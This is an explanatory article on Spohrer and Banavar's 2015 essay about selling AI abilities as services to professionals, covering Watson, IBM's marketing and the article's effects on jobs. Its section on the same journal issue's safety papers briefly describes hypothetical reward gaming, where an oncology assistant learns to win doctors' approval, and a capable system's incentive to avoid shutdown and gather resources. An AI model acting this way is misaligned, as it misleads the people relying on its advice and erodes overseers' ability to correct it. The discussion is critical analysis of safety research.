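# "Cognition as a Service": Jim Spohrer and Guruduth Banavar's 2015 case for AI that augments professionals

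## What is the article, and who wrote it?

*Cognition as a Service* (2015), by Jim Spohrer and Guruduth Banavar, is an article about how businesses would come to use artificial intelligence. Both worked at IBM Research. They argued that machine abilities such as understanding language would go on sale as a service to any organisation, and that professionals who used them would become more creative and productive. They expected these gains to raise the output of whole industries and eventually the gross domestic product of regions and nations. They thought this would happen within "this and the next decade", or by about the end of the 2020s.

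The article appeared on pages 71 to 86 of volume 36, number 4 of AI Magazine, the quarterly of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers. The issue is labeled Winter 2015 and dated 31 December. The article's subtitle, *An Industry Perspective*, fairly alerts readers to a possible bias, since both writers worked for a company that was already selling in the market they described.

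### The authors

Spohrer studied physics at MIT, where he wrote an undergraduate thesis measuring how neighbouring sounds run into one another when people talk. From 1978 to 1982 he worked on machine learning for speech recognition at Verbex, a Massachusetts firm that Exxon's venture arm acquired. His CV, *Jim Spohrer Dossier* (2020), then lists a doctorate at Yale, for which he built simulations of students learning to program, and nine years at Apple working on tutoring software and the tools for making it. He moved to IBM at the end of the 1990s.

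Spohrer's best-known work at IBM had little to do with AI. In 2002 a colleague, Paul Maglio, asked him to lead a "Human Sciences" team at the company's Almaden laboratory in San Jose. Spohrer suggested calling it Service Research instead and tying it to the part of IBM that ran other companies' computing systems and advised on them. IBM's revenue from services had just overtaken its hardware and software sales combined, but the company did almost no research on services. He and Maglio went on to promote service science, the study of how people, organisations and technology work together to create value for one another. The US Congress defined the field in a 2007 law as a mix of computer science, engineering, management and the social and legal sciences meant to encourage innovation "in how organizations create value". A service scientist sees a hospital as a system of people and tools, and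 is interested in a new machine ability mostly for how it changes the work. "Cognition as a Service" shows the same way of thinking in its discussion of professions and regions.

From 2009, Spohrer directed IBM's Global University Programs, which paid for research and teaching at several hundred universities. He still held that job, and was not running an AI laboratory, when the article appeared. His CV says the job ended in 2016 in one place and 2017 in another.

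In 2015, Banavar was Vice President of Cognitive Computing at IBM Research, responsible for the next generation of the systems that IBM called Watson, according to *Cognitive Systems Seminar Series* (Key, 2015), which announced his talk at Georgia Tech that November. Like Spohrer, he had previously worked on services. According to AS/COA's *Dr. Guruduth Banavar*, an earlier speaker biography, he had directed IBM Research in India, where he helped set up a centre for services research and mobile computing. He then became chief technology officer of IBM's public-sector business and worked on its Smarter Cities programme, which sold technology for running transport, public safety and other city services. One result was a city operations centre in Rio de Janeiro. He led the Watson research until April 2017, according to Stony Brook University's *Guruduth Banavar, PhD*, and then left for Viome,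 a health company.

### Cognitive computing and Watson

In the 2010s, "cognitive computing" was IBM's preferred name for systems that learn from data, handle ordinary language and give answers with a stated degree of confidence. A machine built to do this was called a "cognitive system". Wladawsky-Berger (2013), writing after a colloquium at IBM's main laboratory, quoted the company's definition, which included language processing and machine learning. It also gave the purpose, to "extend and magnify human expertise", and the customers, who were scientists, engineers, lawyers and other professionals. IBM was therefore already describing augmentation, the use of machines to extend what people can do instead of replacing them, two years before Spohrer and Banavar published. In *Cognitive Computing*, an abstract for a physics conference, Banavar (2015) gave a more technical account, in which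 large amounts of new data and new machine-learning methods had strengthened older AI programs that reason, producing a new class of system.

The best-known system was Watson. In January 2011 it beat two human champions at Jeopardy!, an American quiz show, in a match that aired a month later. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, says the work took almost four years.

In *Jeopardy!*, the first contestant to press a buzzer after a clue may respond. Contestants win the clue's dollar value if they are right and lose it if they are wrong, so those who can't tell what they know from what they are guessing will lose money. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, studied nearly 2,000 past games and found that winners typically got to answer 40 to 50 percent of the clues and were right on 85 to 95 percent of those. IBM already had a respectable question-answering program, and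 the team spent four weeks adapting it to the game. The adapted program got 13 percent of the clues right, and fewer than half right even among the 5 percent where it was most confident.

What the team built in its place, an architecture named DeepQA, works in stages.

The program first parses the clue to work out its grammar and what kind of answer it needs. Often a single word indicates the type of answer. One chess clue contains the phrase "this maneuver", so the answer ("castling") should be a maneuver. The team counted about 2,500 such type words in a sample of 20,000 clues, and the 200 most common covered less than half the sample, so preparing a list of possible answers for each type wasn't feasible. The program also has to break some clues into parts. For a clue about which of the four countries without US diplomatic relations lies farthest north, it has to find the four countries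 before it can compare them.

Next, Watson searched widely for possible answers. It had no internet connection during play, so it used a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, from which it pulled several hundred candidates. Most were poor, but the designers accepted that because later stages could not recover an answer that this search missed. For about 85 percent of questions, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. A quick check of each candidate then cut the list to roughly 100.

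Gathering and scoring evidence took the most computation. Watson searched again for each surviving candidate, adding the candidate to the terms of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the passages it found. For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", for example, the search might find the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". One scorer counts the words that the clue and passage share, giving more weight to rare ones. Another looks for the longest matching sequence, here the date. Neither can separate Ford from Nixon, since both names are in the sentence. A third scorer compares who did what to whom, and it rates Nixon higher because the clue describes the person who was pardoned. Other scorers checked dates and places. When a clue mentioned a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and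 Thoreau, and the date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born two centuries later.

Watson then merged candidates that were the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined each candidate's scores into a confidence, an estimate of the chance that it was correct. A statistical model trained on old questions with known answers determined how much each kind of score counted. When asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, a plain search engine favoured Bolivia, because a border dispute had put Bolivia in the news. Watson chose Argentina, because its evidence on geography and the reliability of sources outweighed Bolivia's popularity.

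Last, Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence was high enough, given the state of the game. Ferrucci and colleagues calculated how much this could help a system that would get 40 percent of questions right if it answered every one. If its confidence scores are perfectly informative, it can answer only the half with the highest scores and get 80 percent of those right, because all its correct answers fall in that half. If the scores are meaningless, it still gets 40 percent right, however selective it is.

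Early versions of Watson needed two hours per question on one processor. Spreading the work over about 2,500 processor cores cut this to three to five seconds. By 2010, Watson attempted 70 percent of questions and got about 85 percent of those right.

The team warned that one or two televised games are too few to measure question answering, and relied on tests with more than 2,000 unseen clues. A larger limit on what the results show about professional work is that most clues ask for a single fact that somebody has already written down, and a lawyer's or doctor's question often has no such answer. The team also tried the system on a different set of factual questions, from a long-running research competition, where it scored 51 percent unmodified and 67 percent after the engineers had adapted and retrained it. That is decent evidence that the design could be adapted to a new subject, with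 work, as long as the questions stayed factual.

The Jeopardy! machine was also nothing like a service. IBM's *AAAI Talk on Cognitive Computing* (2013) compares it with two later versions of Watson. The original used 2,880 cores to serve a single user and took more than five days to retrain. Its successor ran on one server, for thousands of users, with a library of medical texts. The third version is a cloud service for millions, which was probably still mostly a plan in 2013. By 2015 Banavar was describing Watson as a family of systems, some of which searched scientific literature for new findings or worked with images and video. Selyukh (2015), who interviewed him for public radio that October, reported that IBM was letting startups and businesses in health care, energy, education and food use Watson.

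In its simplest form, cognition as a service means supplying machine abilities on demand to other people's software and products. Suppliers usually did this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. For example, a developer at an insurance firm writes a few lines of code that send a customer's letter over the internet to the supplier's computers, which return a list of the complaints in it a moment later. The insurer never owns or trains the system that reads the letter.

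### An issue about orthoses

AI Magazine's Winter 2015 special issue was about "cognitive orthoses", a term from medicine. The editors' introduction, *Cognitive Orthoses* (Ford, Hayes and colleagues, 2015), defined an orthosis as a device that corrects or amplifies an ability a person already has, unlike a prosthesis, which replaces a missing one. Its example is eyeglasses, which extend the wearer's sight but "would never pass a Turing test for being an eye".

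The joke had a target. In the Turing test a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and the editors thought that this ambition had misdirected AI for decades. They compared it to the early attempts at flight, whose inventors copied feathers and flapping until the Wright brothers asked about lift and thrust instead. Applied AI, on their view, should aim at "amplified intelligence", and computers would become "our amplifiers and teammates" instead of rivals. (Banavar, as it happens, was then one of a group of researchers trying to devise a new Turing test, according to Selyukh.)

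Much of the issue stayed close to the medical sense of "orthosis". *AI Magazine* Vol. 36 No. 4 (2015) lists articles on exoskeletons, rehabilitation robots, teaching software and why people still need lessons in using a search engine, along with a letter and a paper on the risks of AI. Spohrer and Banavar's contribution is less obviously related, but a cognitive system for professionals, as IBM defined it, closely fits the definition of an orthosis because it is supposed to help an engineer, for example, do more of what she can already do. Spohrer also had older ties to the idea. He had been involved since 1998 with the institute of Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who made "augmenting human intellect" a research programme in the 1960s, and in 2004 he published a paper with Engelbart on enhancing human performance.

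The editors also held that fit is the most important feature of an orthosis, and that many aids, such as glasses, need fitting to the individual. This is harder to reconcile with a service for everyone, because an ability that thousands of firms reach through the same API starts out general. Somebody still has to fit it to each hospital or law office, much as engineers had to retrain Watson before it did well on a new set of questions.

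The article has had a modest reach. In his December 2020 CV, Spohrer counted 46 citations for it, against about 1,600 for a 2007 paper on service systems that he wrote with Maglio and others. He cited the article himself in service-science.info's *a new “science of cognitive computing” curriculum*, a blog post about courses he was preparing for IBM's partner universities. F. G. Filip, who works on decision support systems (software that helps managers choose between options), used it in his lectures. According to a summary of them, service-science.info's *Perspectives on Decision Support Systems*, Filip placed the article at the end of a line that starts with Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and runs through J. C. R. Licklider, an early advocate of partnership between people and computers, to Watson.

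## How was cognition as a service supposed to help professionals?

By 2015, researchers had been promising a partnership between people and computers for more than half a century. Spohrer and Banavar started from the obvious doubt that AI would succeed this time, since it had disappointed before and its main ingredients (machine learning, language processing, and programs that propose hypotheses and weigh the evidence for them) were all old. In service-science.info's *A Very Brief History of Cognitive Assistants*, Spohrer listed forerunners including a checkers program from 1956, the 1966 chatbot Eliza, and MYCIN, a program begun in the 1970s that proposed diagnoses for infections and attached a degree of certainty to each. In *Cognitive Systems For Every Occupation*, a draft essay from May 2014, he also recalled the "AI winters", when overblown claims had helped to cut the field's funding,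 and he thought sceptics were right to ask "Why now?"

### Why this time might be different

In their abstract, Spohrer and Banavar say only in general terms that better components, "combined with other factors", had made cognitive systems commercially viable. Banavar credited new data and learning methods. In his draft, Spohrer adds a more specific and more debatable reason, linked data. This is information that people publish on the web in a form that lets a program follow connections from one item to the next, for example from a film to its director and then to the town where she was born.

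Early AI programs relied on facts people had typed in, and chaining those facts together soon produced too many possibilities, a problem called the combinatorial explosion. If every fact leads to 100 others, for example, there are 10,000 chains of two steps and a million of three. Spohrer argued that people writing for the web had already marked which connections matter. The words in a Jeopardy! clue usually lead to a document containing the answer within one "hop" from page to page, and sometimes within three to five, so a program can search close to the clue and ignore the rest. He thought linked data also eased the old shortages of facts, memory, computing power and ways to represent knowledge on a large scale.

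The argument is good for one hop and gets weaker from there, because an encyclopedia page can link to hundreds of others and five hops bring much of the explosion back. Some clues also need a calculation that no page contains. Spohrer's example asks for the most common first letter among the names of US states, and he gives the answer as M. (N ties with it, at eight states each.)

Spohrer recognised that professional work raises a bigger difficulty. He compared a professional certification exam to a school reading test with a passage one or two dozen books long, and linked data might help with such an exam. But lawyers also have to build arguments for and against several options when no single answer is right, and journalists have to summarise events. Following links finds material for these tasks but doesn't complete them. Most of the material also isn't linked data. In *Help Wanted* (Stein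 and Spohrer, 2014), a set of slides for an AI symposium, Spohrer and his IBM colleague Frank Stein put the unstructured share of the world's data, such as ordinary prose, at 80 percent. Spohrer concluded that building these systems was still very hard work, "but no longer impossibly hard".

### From chips to clouds

Spohrer and Banavar expected cognition as a service "at all scales", from chips to smartphones to public and private clouds. At the small end, IBM had TrueNorth, a 2014 chip from SyNAPSE, a US defence research programme. Its designers laid out its circuits as a network of a million artificial neurons with 250 million connections, unlike an ordinary computer, which moves data back and forth between a separate memory and processor. TrueNorth drew only 70 milliwatts, according to Stein and Spohrer. A chip that uses so little power could in principle recognise sounds or images inside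 a phone or a sensor, without sending everything to a data centre.

The largest systems were clouds. Many customers share a public cloud's computers over the internet, while a private cloud serves one organisation, which suits a hospital that keeps patient records under its own control. IBM's Watson Developer Cloud offered AI services on Bluemix, the company's public platform for building and running software. In November 2014 it had eight services, all still test versions, with a free 30-day trial. Each performed a narrow task. One identified the likely language of a text. Another, Concept Expansion, could recognise "the Big Apple" as a name for New York City. Message Resonance scored how well a chosen audience would receive a draft, but the only audience available at the time was people who discuss cloud computing.

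In July 2015 IBM moved three services out of testing, for speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis (BigDATAwire, 2015). Developers could combine such services in one program. For example, a program could use speech recognition to transcribe an English caller's words, translation to put the text into Spanish, and speech synthesis to read the result aloud. The developer would need to know very little about how any of the services worked.

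One service, Tradeoff Analytics, dealt directly with decisions. eWEEK gives the example of choosing a mortgage and says the service used Pareto filtering, which discards any option if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This removes a loan with a higher rate and a higher fee than another, but keeps one with a lower rate and a higher fee, because some borrowers would prefer it. The service then displayed the remaining options and left the choice to the user.

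IBM built its own products from the same parts. It added "advisors" for customer service, research, medical decisions and policy on top of the shared services, then built editions for particular fields, including oncology, wealth management and cooking, on top of the advisors. IBM addressed the problem of fit that the special issue's editors had raised by keeping the lower layers general and tailoring the higher ones. The tailoring still took a lot of work. Bluemix's question-answering service covered only travel and health care, and it was untrained. IBM offered it as a demonstration, and eWEEK described its output as "not always highly accurate".

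### Learning, language and levels

Search engines and design software already helped professionals, so Spohrer needed a way to tell a cognitive assistant from what he called a "good tool". He proposed three requirements. An assistant must learn, at first from examples of right and wrong answers and later from its user's corrections. It must handle ordinary language and eventually gestures and diagrams too. And it must give levels of confidence for several possible answers, so that the user can weigh them. (He suggested "limbs" as a fourth requirement for robots.)

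He then applied the test to products of the day. Apple's Siri handled language but did little learning and gave little indication of its confidence. WolframAlpha, a website that computes answers to questions typed in plain English, returned either one answer or none, so he called it a good tool on its way to becoming an assistant. Watson had all three abilities on Jeopardy!, but Spohrer would count it as an assistant only if somebody packaged it to help a person play. His definition therefore depends on the machine's role as well as its abilities. In service-science.info's *Some articles relevant to building bio-inspired design cognitive assistants*, he applied the same test to engineers' drawing software. It would become an assistant once several engineers could talk and gesture to it, teach it with examples, and see how confident it was in each proposed design.

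Suppose an oncologist has to choose a treatment for a patient whose cancer has come back. The steps below follow Stein and Spohrer's outline of a question-answering service and their description of Watson's oncology adviser, but the patient, treatments and percentages are illustrative.

1. The doctor submits the case. The Jeopardy! machine took two or three sentences of input, and its successor took up to 20 pages, enough for a good part of a medical record.
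2. The service picks out the facts. Programs called annotators label the items in a text and work out how they relate. In one sentence from a research paper, they identify two proteins, recognise the verb as a kind of chemical change to a protein, and determine which protein acts on the other and where.
3. It searches for possible treatments and evidence about them. The oncology adviser drew on more than 600,000 pieces of evidence and two million pages of text from 42 publications.
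4. It scores the evidence and returns a ranked list, for example treatment A at 70 percent, B at 20 percent and C at 10 percent, with the passages behind each score.
5. The doctor reads the evidence. She sees that the main trial of treatment A excluded people with weak kidneys, which her patient has, and chooses B.
6. She records her choice and her reason, and the service's engineers can use the case to train it further.

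The percentages in the fourth step are harder to check than Watson's confidence on Jeopardy! clues. Those clues have known answers, so engineers could test whether Watson was right about 70 percent of the time when its confidence was 70 percent, but a cancer case has no known right answer to test against. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, trained the adviser, and IBM counted more than 5,000 hours of training by doctors and analysts. If the adviser learned from those experts' choices, 70 percent is an estimate of how likely the experts are to pick treatment A, and a patient could easily mistake it for the chance that the treatment will work.

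The last step has problems too, because the doctor records her choice on the day but may not learn for months whether it was a good one. If she accepts treatment A mainly because it came top of the list, the record will look like independent support for the service's advice. Stein and Spohrer also left open whether each user or the whole organisation should train a cog. If only one doctor trains it, it has few cases to learn from. Training by everybody provides more cases but can spread one doctor's bad habit to all the others.

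### An assistant for every occupation

Spohrer wanted to repeat this for every kind of job. His draft opens with the entry for "Architect" in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, an American catalogue of jobs. The entry lists tasks such as consulting clients, preparing drawings, estimating costs and inspecting building sites. He reasoned that every profession also has a body of knowledge that universities write down and teach, so its textbooks could supply a cog with concepts, case studies, and questions with answers. He expected university researchers to do much of the building through the Cognitive Systems Institute, a programme he led, and student teams to start companies on IBM's platform.

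Cogs for different jobs might share components. When Spohrer searched O*NET, an online database of occupations, he found "manage" in 715 descriptions, "communicate" in 428 and "design" in 415. A component for design work might therefore be useful in many jobs, although a hairdresser and a bridge engineer don't design in the same way.

IBM's practical advice was narrower than "every occupation". According to an IBM Redbooks guide for customers, cognitive systems work best where expertise is scarce and there are vast amounts of data, much of it text that only people can read. Oncology fits that description well, but an occupation such as roofing doesn't. The assistants Stein and Spohrer listed as in progress in late 2014 were for oncology, medical records, online shopping, cooking, IBM's new employees and its sales staff.

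In his slide talk *The Future of Work in the Cognitive Computing Era*, Banavar shared this ambition. He arranged machine abilities in levels, from standardised tests for nine-year-olds through university entrance exams to the exams for lawyers, accountants and nurses. Exams make progress easy to measure, but people who pass them still have a lot to learn on the job. Banavar seems to have recognised this, since his higher levels also include managing people and grasping "undocumented practices", which by definition are not in the textbooks Spohrer wanted to build from.

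Spohrer also expected a cog's role to grow. *A Framework of Enhanced Performance* (Siddike, Spohrer and colleagues, 2018) describes a progression from tool to assistant to collaborator to coach. For the oncologist, a tool would find the papers she asks for and an assistant would rank the treatments. A collaborator might question her plan and offer another, and a coach would notice that she keeps overlooking kidney function and help her stop. In *Reading and thinking*, a 2016 post on service-science.info, Spohrer added "mediator" at the end and called the sequence a progression in trust as well as capability. That seems right, because a coach has to judge its user, and few professionals would accept judgment from a machine they don't trust even to find the papers. Stein and Spohrer had no answer yet to the trust problem. They asked how a user could know that a cog had followed her instructions,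 and how it could explain results it reached by methods she doesn't use herself.

### From the professional to GDP

Spohrer and Banavar expected that helping professionals would in turn help teams, industries and GDP, and they had real arguments for the first step. Spohrer's draft compares a cog to a great executive assistant, who finds the presentation from three years ago, gathers comments on a draft and keeps track of the rules, leaving the boss more time to think. Few people have ever had such help, and a cog could give it to everyone. *The Future of Knowledge Work* (Hamm, 2015) published a version of a talk that Banavar was about to give in Sweden. Banavar argued that professionals have more to read than they can manage and decide on incomplete information, so a machine that captures expertise would "make the rest of us more like the best". Both men therefore expected large gains for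 people who weren't already at the top of their field. On creativity, Stein and Spohrer reported that Watson had helped researchers find seven potential targets related to p53, a protein involved in cancer, and 11 existing drugs that might treat malaria, though such leads are of little use until someone has tested them.

The case for teams and industries is much less developed. Stein and Spohrer listed how several cogs would work with a team of people among their open questions. The closest Spohrer's drafts come to an argument about industries is the claim that improving the weakest performers improves the whole organisation.

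Spohrer wrote on service-science.info that the 2,000 companies on Forbes magazine's list of the largest public firms had revenue equal to nearly a third of world GDP and employed about 100 million people. If each employee had a cog that made them twice as productive and creative, he argued, "you move the needle on the GDP of the planet".

This treats revenue as if it were GDP. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $40, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $100, and the baker sells the bread for $150. Their revenues total $290, but GDP rises by only $150, because the price of the bread already includes the wheat and flour. The big firms' share of world output was therefore well below a third. The doubling is also an assumption, for which Spohrer gave no evidence, and he admitted that productivity and creativity are hard to measure in many professions. The GDP calculation also leaves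 out the cost of building the assistants. In service-science.info's *Building cognitive assistants is hard work*, Spohrer asked whether the benefits justify that cost and which occupations would repay the investment best.

### Augmenting or replacing

IBM argued for cogs on the grounds that they would augment people's abilities. In Hamm's version of the talk, people contribute common sense, value judgments and self-direction, machines contribute large-scale mathematics and pattern recognition, and the two do better together than either does alone.

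Spohrer wrote in his draft that organisations rank their staff and that the lowest-ranked have the most room to improve, so "boosting their performance or replacing them with more qualified employees" can be key to better results. He meant replacing them with other people, not machines. But a good enough cog would change who counts as qualified. If it brings an average underwriter close to the best one, an insurer has less reason to dismiss the average underwriter or to pay extra for the best. The abstract refers to "augmenting and scaling expertise", where scaling means that an expert's knowledge can serve people who never hire the expert.

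In the same draft, Spohrer writes that the best assistants help the people they serve "to up their games", while an assistant who merely covers for a disorganised boss does harm in the long run. Good service avoids "debilitating dependency" and builds ability on both sides, except in end-of-life care. One practical test of augmentation is to take the cog away after a year and see whether the professional works better or worse than before. But a supplier that charges by use earns less from a customer who has learned to manage alone, and Spohrer's draft doesn't discuss how to pay for a cog that makes itself less necessary.

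Even a cog that passes this test can eliminate jobs. If ten clerks handle 1,000 insurance claims a week and a cog doubles what each can do, all ten are augmented, but the insurer needs only five of them to handle the same claims. Whether it keeps the others depends on demand. If the cost of the service halves and customers then buy more than twice as much, employment rises. That could happen with legal advice, which many people can't afford. It is unlikely with car insurance claims, because cheaper paperwork doesn't lead to more accidents.

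Banavar made this point in his slides, writing that occupations "restructure to meet elastic demand" and taking two examples from the economist James Bessen. People had dismissed licensed practical nurses as obsolete three decades earlier, yet their number had since grown by 37 percent and their hourly wages by 24 percent. The number of bank tellers had kept growing despite cash machines, as tellers moved from counting money to looking after customers. These examples show that new technology doesn't have to shrink an occupation, but two are too few to show how often it does.

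Spohrer relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. By the same reasoning, people will have something useful to do however good machines get. But the principle doesn't guarantee what that work will pay, and if a machine types for almost nothing, the secretary can't charge much more.

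The line between augmentation and automation is also unclear within a single job. IBM Research was developing an office assistant that would act "on behalf of the person it is representing", and Stein and Spohrer asked whether a cog could recognise routine work and automate it without training from the user. Each task a professional hands over is automated, even if the job as a whole is augmented, and Stein and Spohrer left open how to divide the work. Rouse and Spohrer (2018) later compared automating intelligence with augmenting it in medical diagnosis, insurance underwriting and driverless cars. The doctor and the underwriter might still make the final decision, but a driverless car that works as intended replaces the driver.

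## How did the article fit IBM's "cognitive era" message about AI?

Spohrer and Banavar made the same case as IBM, in places in nearly the same words. Spohrer attached to his May 2014 draft an overview of cognitive computing by Steve Hamm, a former BusinessWeek journalist who wrote for IBM. Hamm promised that the technology would boost "the productivity and creativity of individuals and teams, thereby transforming industries and professions". The next year Spohrer and Banavar promised that it would boost "the creativity and productivity of professionals and their teams" and "transform professions, industries, and regions". Their main addition was the claim about regions, including regional GDP.

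Hamm had been telling this story since at least 2013, when he and John Kelly, the head of IBM Research, published *Smart Machines: IBM's Watson and the Era of Cognitive Computing*. Kelly later said they wrote it "before it was a popular subject", according to Worth's *IBM's John Kelly on AI, Cognitive Computing & Security*.

Both authors had a commercial interest in the article's argument, as its subtitle indicates. That interest applied to what IBM said about risk as well as productivity, because customers are slower to buy a system if they expect conflict with their staff or fear losing control of it.

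### The October 2015 campaign

On 6 October 2015, about twelve weeks before the article came out, IBM began a company-wide campaign for "cognitive business". In *The Rise of Cognitive Business*, Hamm (2015) compared it to the 1964 launch of System/360, the family of mainframes that made IBM dominant in computing. He divided the history of computing into three eras: tabulating machines, which had made a detailed national census possible; programmable computers, which had led to space exploration and the internet; and cognitive systems, which would learn from data and people.

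Watson had grown from one application into 28 cloud services, up from the eight on Bluemix the previous November. Hamm wrote that each represented "a different mode of thinking". That is an exaggeration for one of his examples, Tradeoff Analytics, a useful service that removes a mortgage from the list if another loan is better.

He also wrote that cognitive systems "never get old", because they keep learning and so gain value with time. But a system that learns from poor or outdated examples can lose value, and people who had to install these systems were less sure than he was. IBM's *Live Blogging from the Cognitive Colloquium* records a panel discussion in which Jerome Pesenti, a vice president in charge of Watson's core technology, said that customers often didn't understand what training data they needed or didn't collect it. He added that people had an incentive to overestimate a system's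 quality.

Spohrer and Banavar were generally more careful than Hamm and Kelly. In their abstract, services are "beginning to appear", they "can help" with big data, and the economic gains come "ultimately". They promised no cures, whereas Kelly called cognitive computing the best and "perhaps our only" chance to help tackle problems such as cancer and climate change. In his drafts, Spohrer also dwells on how hard the systems are to build, which Hamm does not do in his launch post. But the article is bolder about the economy. It forecasts a rise in GDP, and neither Hamm's post nor Kelly's essay does.

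### Neither sentience nor autonomy

Kelly made IBM's fullest statement on risk from this period in *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, an essay that the Computing Research Association ran as a profile of IBM Research. He complained that Hollywood and the media had misrepresented AI, and he distinguished their version from IBM's. "None of this involves either sentience or autonomy on the part of machines," he wrote. He divided the work between people and machines much as Banavar did.

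Kelly proposed to judge cognitive systems by practical results, such as return on investment, cured diseases and saved lives, instead of by a Turing test. This standard is sensible but demanding. In June 2017, Darrow wrote in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* that it was still unclear how much profit and new business Watson had produced. But the standard counts only benefits. A hospital could save money with a diagnostic system while its doctors gradually lost the ability to notice the system's mistakes.

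On jobs, Kelly argued from history that people had always found more valuable work through new skills, and he saw "no reason to believe it will be different this time". Banavar later made the same argument, quoting the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on how technological progress had accompanied higher overall employment. Both could be right about total employment without addressing the workers who lose out. A weaver who lost his living in 1820 gained little from the jobs of 1860. The argument is also unrelated to augmentation. If it holds, it applies equally to machines that replace people, as power looms did.

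Describing AI as an aid reassures people because it implies that a person keeps the job of deciding and can reject the machine's advice. Whether the person does depends on how the customer uses the service, and a supplier that provides it through an API has little control over that. The API returns the answer to the customer's program. With the same service, an insurer can have its program show the answer to an underwriter or act on it immediately. Even if the underwriter stays, one who must approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

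Autonomy matters here, but Kelly's denial of sentience does not, because a trading program can lose a fortune without feeling anything. IBM's interests were also wider than he suggested. At the colloquium, IBM recorded Kelly saying that self-driving vehicles would have to be cognitive to make instant decisions. Banavar chaired a session there in which Gaurav Sukhatme, a roboticist, described underwater vehicles that worked alone for weeks and made their own decisions as they searched for microbes. Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that people can copy a trained machine, so training one to do neurosurgery would allow "a million machines to do the surgery". Sukhatme's vehicles still assist the marine biologists who tell them what to look for, but the machines Carbonell described would compete with surgeons.

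### The safety papers in the same issue

Kelly described the controversy over AI as the latest dispute between people who believe in progress and people who fear it, and wrote that among scientists "the verdict is in". That is hard to reconcile with the issue of AI Magazine that carried Spohrer and Banavar's article, which begins with *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter* (2015). Nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter by press time, many of them leading AI researchers. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* announced it on 11 January 2015, and the Future of Life Institute's online copy now has 11,251 signatures.

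The letter's signatories thought AI might help to end disease and poverty, and they asked for more research on making it reliable and good for society: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter is mild and describes no catastrophe. In the same issue, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) set out that research in detail in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Several of the problems they raise apply directly to cognition as a service, and calling the service an aid doesn't solve any of them.

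On the economic side, Russell and colleagues asked which jobs would be automated first and whether automation would concentrate income among a few people. They also doubted that real GDP per person would measure the benefits and harms of a heavily automated economy. Spohrer and Banavar's chain of benefits ends with GDP, so their forecast could come true even if many of the professionals they hoped to help became worse off.

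Another is what the paper calls validity. A system can meet its formal requirements and still do something nobody wanted. If a robot vacuum cleaner has to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. The right requirement is a clean floor. Similarly, if engineers reward a cognitive assistant that advises oncologists each time a doctor accepts its first choice, it can raise its score by recommending whatever doctors already believe. Keeping a doctor in charge doesn't help, because the assistant is trained to get her approval.

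Russell and colleagues also wanted research on security, meaning protection against deliberate manipulation, and on control, meaning people's ability to correct a system once it is running. Security matters more when thousands of customers share a service, since one successful attack could reach all of them. They asked, as part of the work on control, how teams of people and computers should divide tasks so that human judgment is used where it is most useful. Augmentation depends on an answer to this question, and Stein and Spohrer had left much the same one open.

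Russell and colleagues' long-term worry was about systems far more capable than Watson. Suppose a system chooses whatever actions best complete its task. Being switched off would leave the task unfinished, so avoiding shutdown would help the system complete it, whatever the task is. Acquiring information, resources and freedom of action would help for similar reasons. The argument doesn't require the system to be sentient or malicious. Researchers call a system without such tendencies "corrigible", and Russell and colleagues thought that work on designing one looked feasible.

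IBM could fairly have replied that Watson only ranked answers. But the paper was about what might come later, and Russell and colleagues argued that even a modest probability of this justified some research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

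The special issue's editors dismissed warnings about the dangers of AI. Ford and colleagues wrote that pundits had spent decades arguing that AI was impossible and now called it the greatest danger ever, much as critics of flight had once done. They mocked futurists who feared that machines would "treat us like domestic pets or worse". They thought HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was dangerous because it was too human, and they saw little point in building artificial humans.

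It's a good joke, but the vacuum cleaner isn't human and still does the wrong thing. The comparison with flight can also support either side, since flying became safe largely because engineers spent decades studying why aircraft crashed.

### What Banavar and Spohrer said about risk

Banavar was the sixteenth person to sign the open letter. On 4 March 2015, less than two months after its release, he spoke at a physics conference in San Antonio, in a session called "Artificial Intelligence: Existential Risk or Boon to Humanity". In his abstract, he predicted that cognitive systems would transform "every industry for the better" and did not mention risk, though he may have discussed it during his 36-minute slot.

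Banavar later called for systems that can explain their recommendations, for tests of bias, and for an ethics adviser to assess systems before they are developed, in *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems* (2016). IBM had set up an internal ethics board. He listed three "myths" influencing the debate, about jobs, privacy and human-like general AI, and concluded that the risks were manageable and that stifling the technology would be far riskier.

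In the same paper, Banavar conceded, as Kelly did not in his essay, that AI systems need values aligned with human ones even when they work alongside people, because a mismatch would spoil the teamwork. He admitted that it was not yet clear what those values should be. To give AI systems such values, he favoured combining fixed rules with learning from how people behave, and he imagined an "ethics API" that developers could adapt to each profession.

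By December, Banavar was making the task sound easier. In *What it Will Take for Us to Trust AI* (2016), he wrote that building in ethical values "is not as difficult as it sounds", since ethical systems consist of rules, as algorithms do. Russell and colleagues had already explained why it is harder than that. They argued that even a literal version of the law was far beyond what programmers could write, and that it would work badly anyway because lawmakers rely on people to interpret the law flexibly. Banavar did not think this work was a reason to delay AI, however, and wrote that delay was "not an option".

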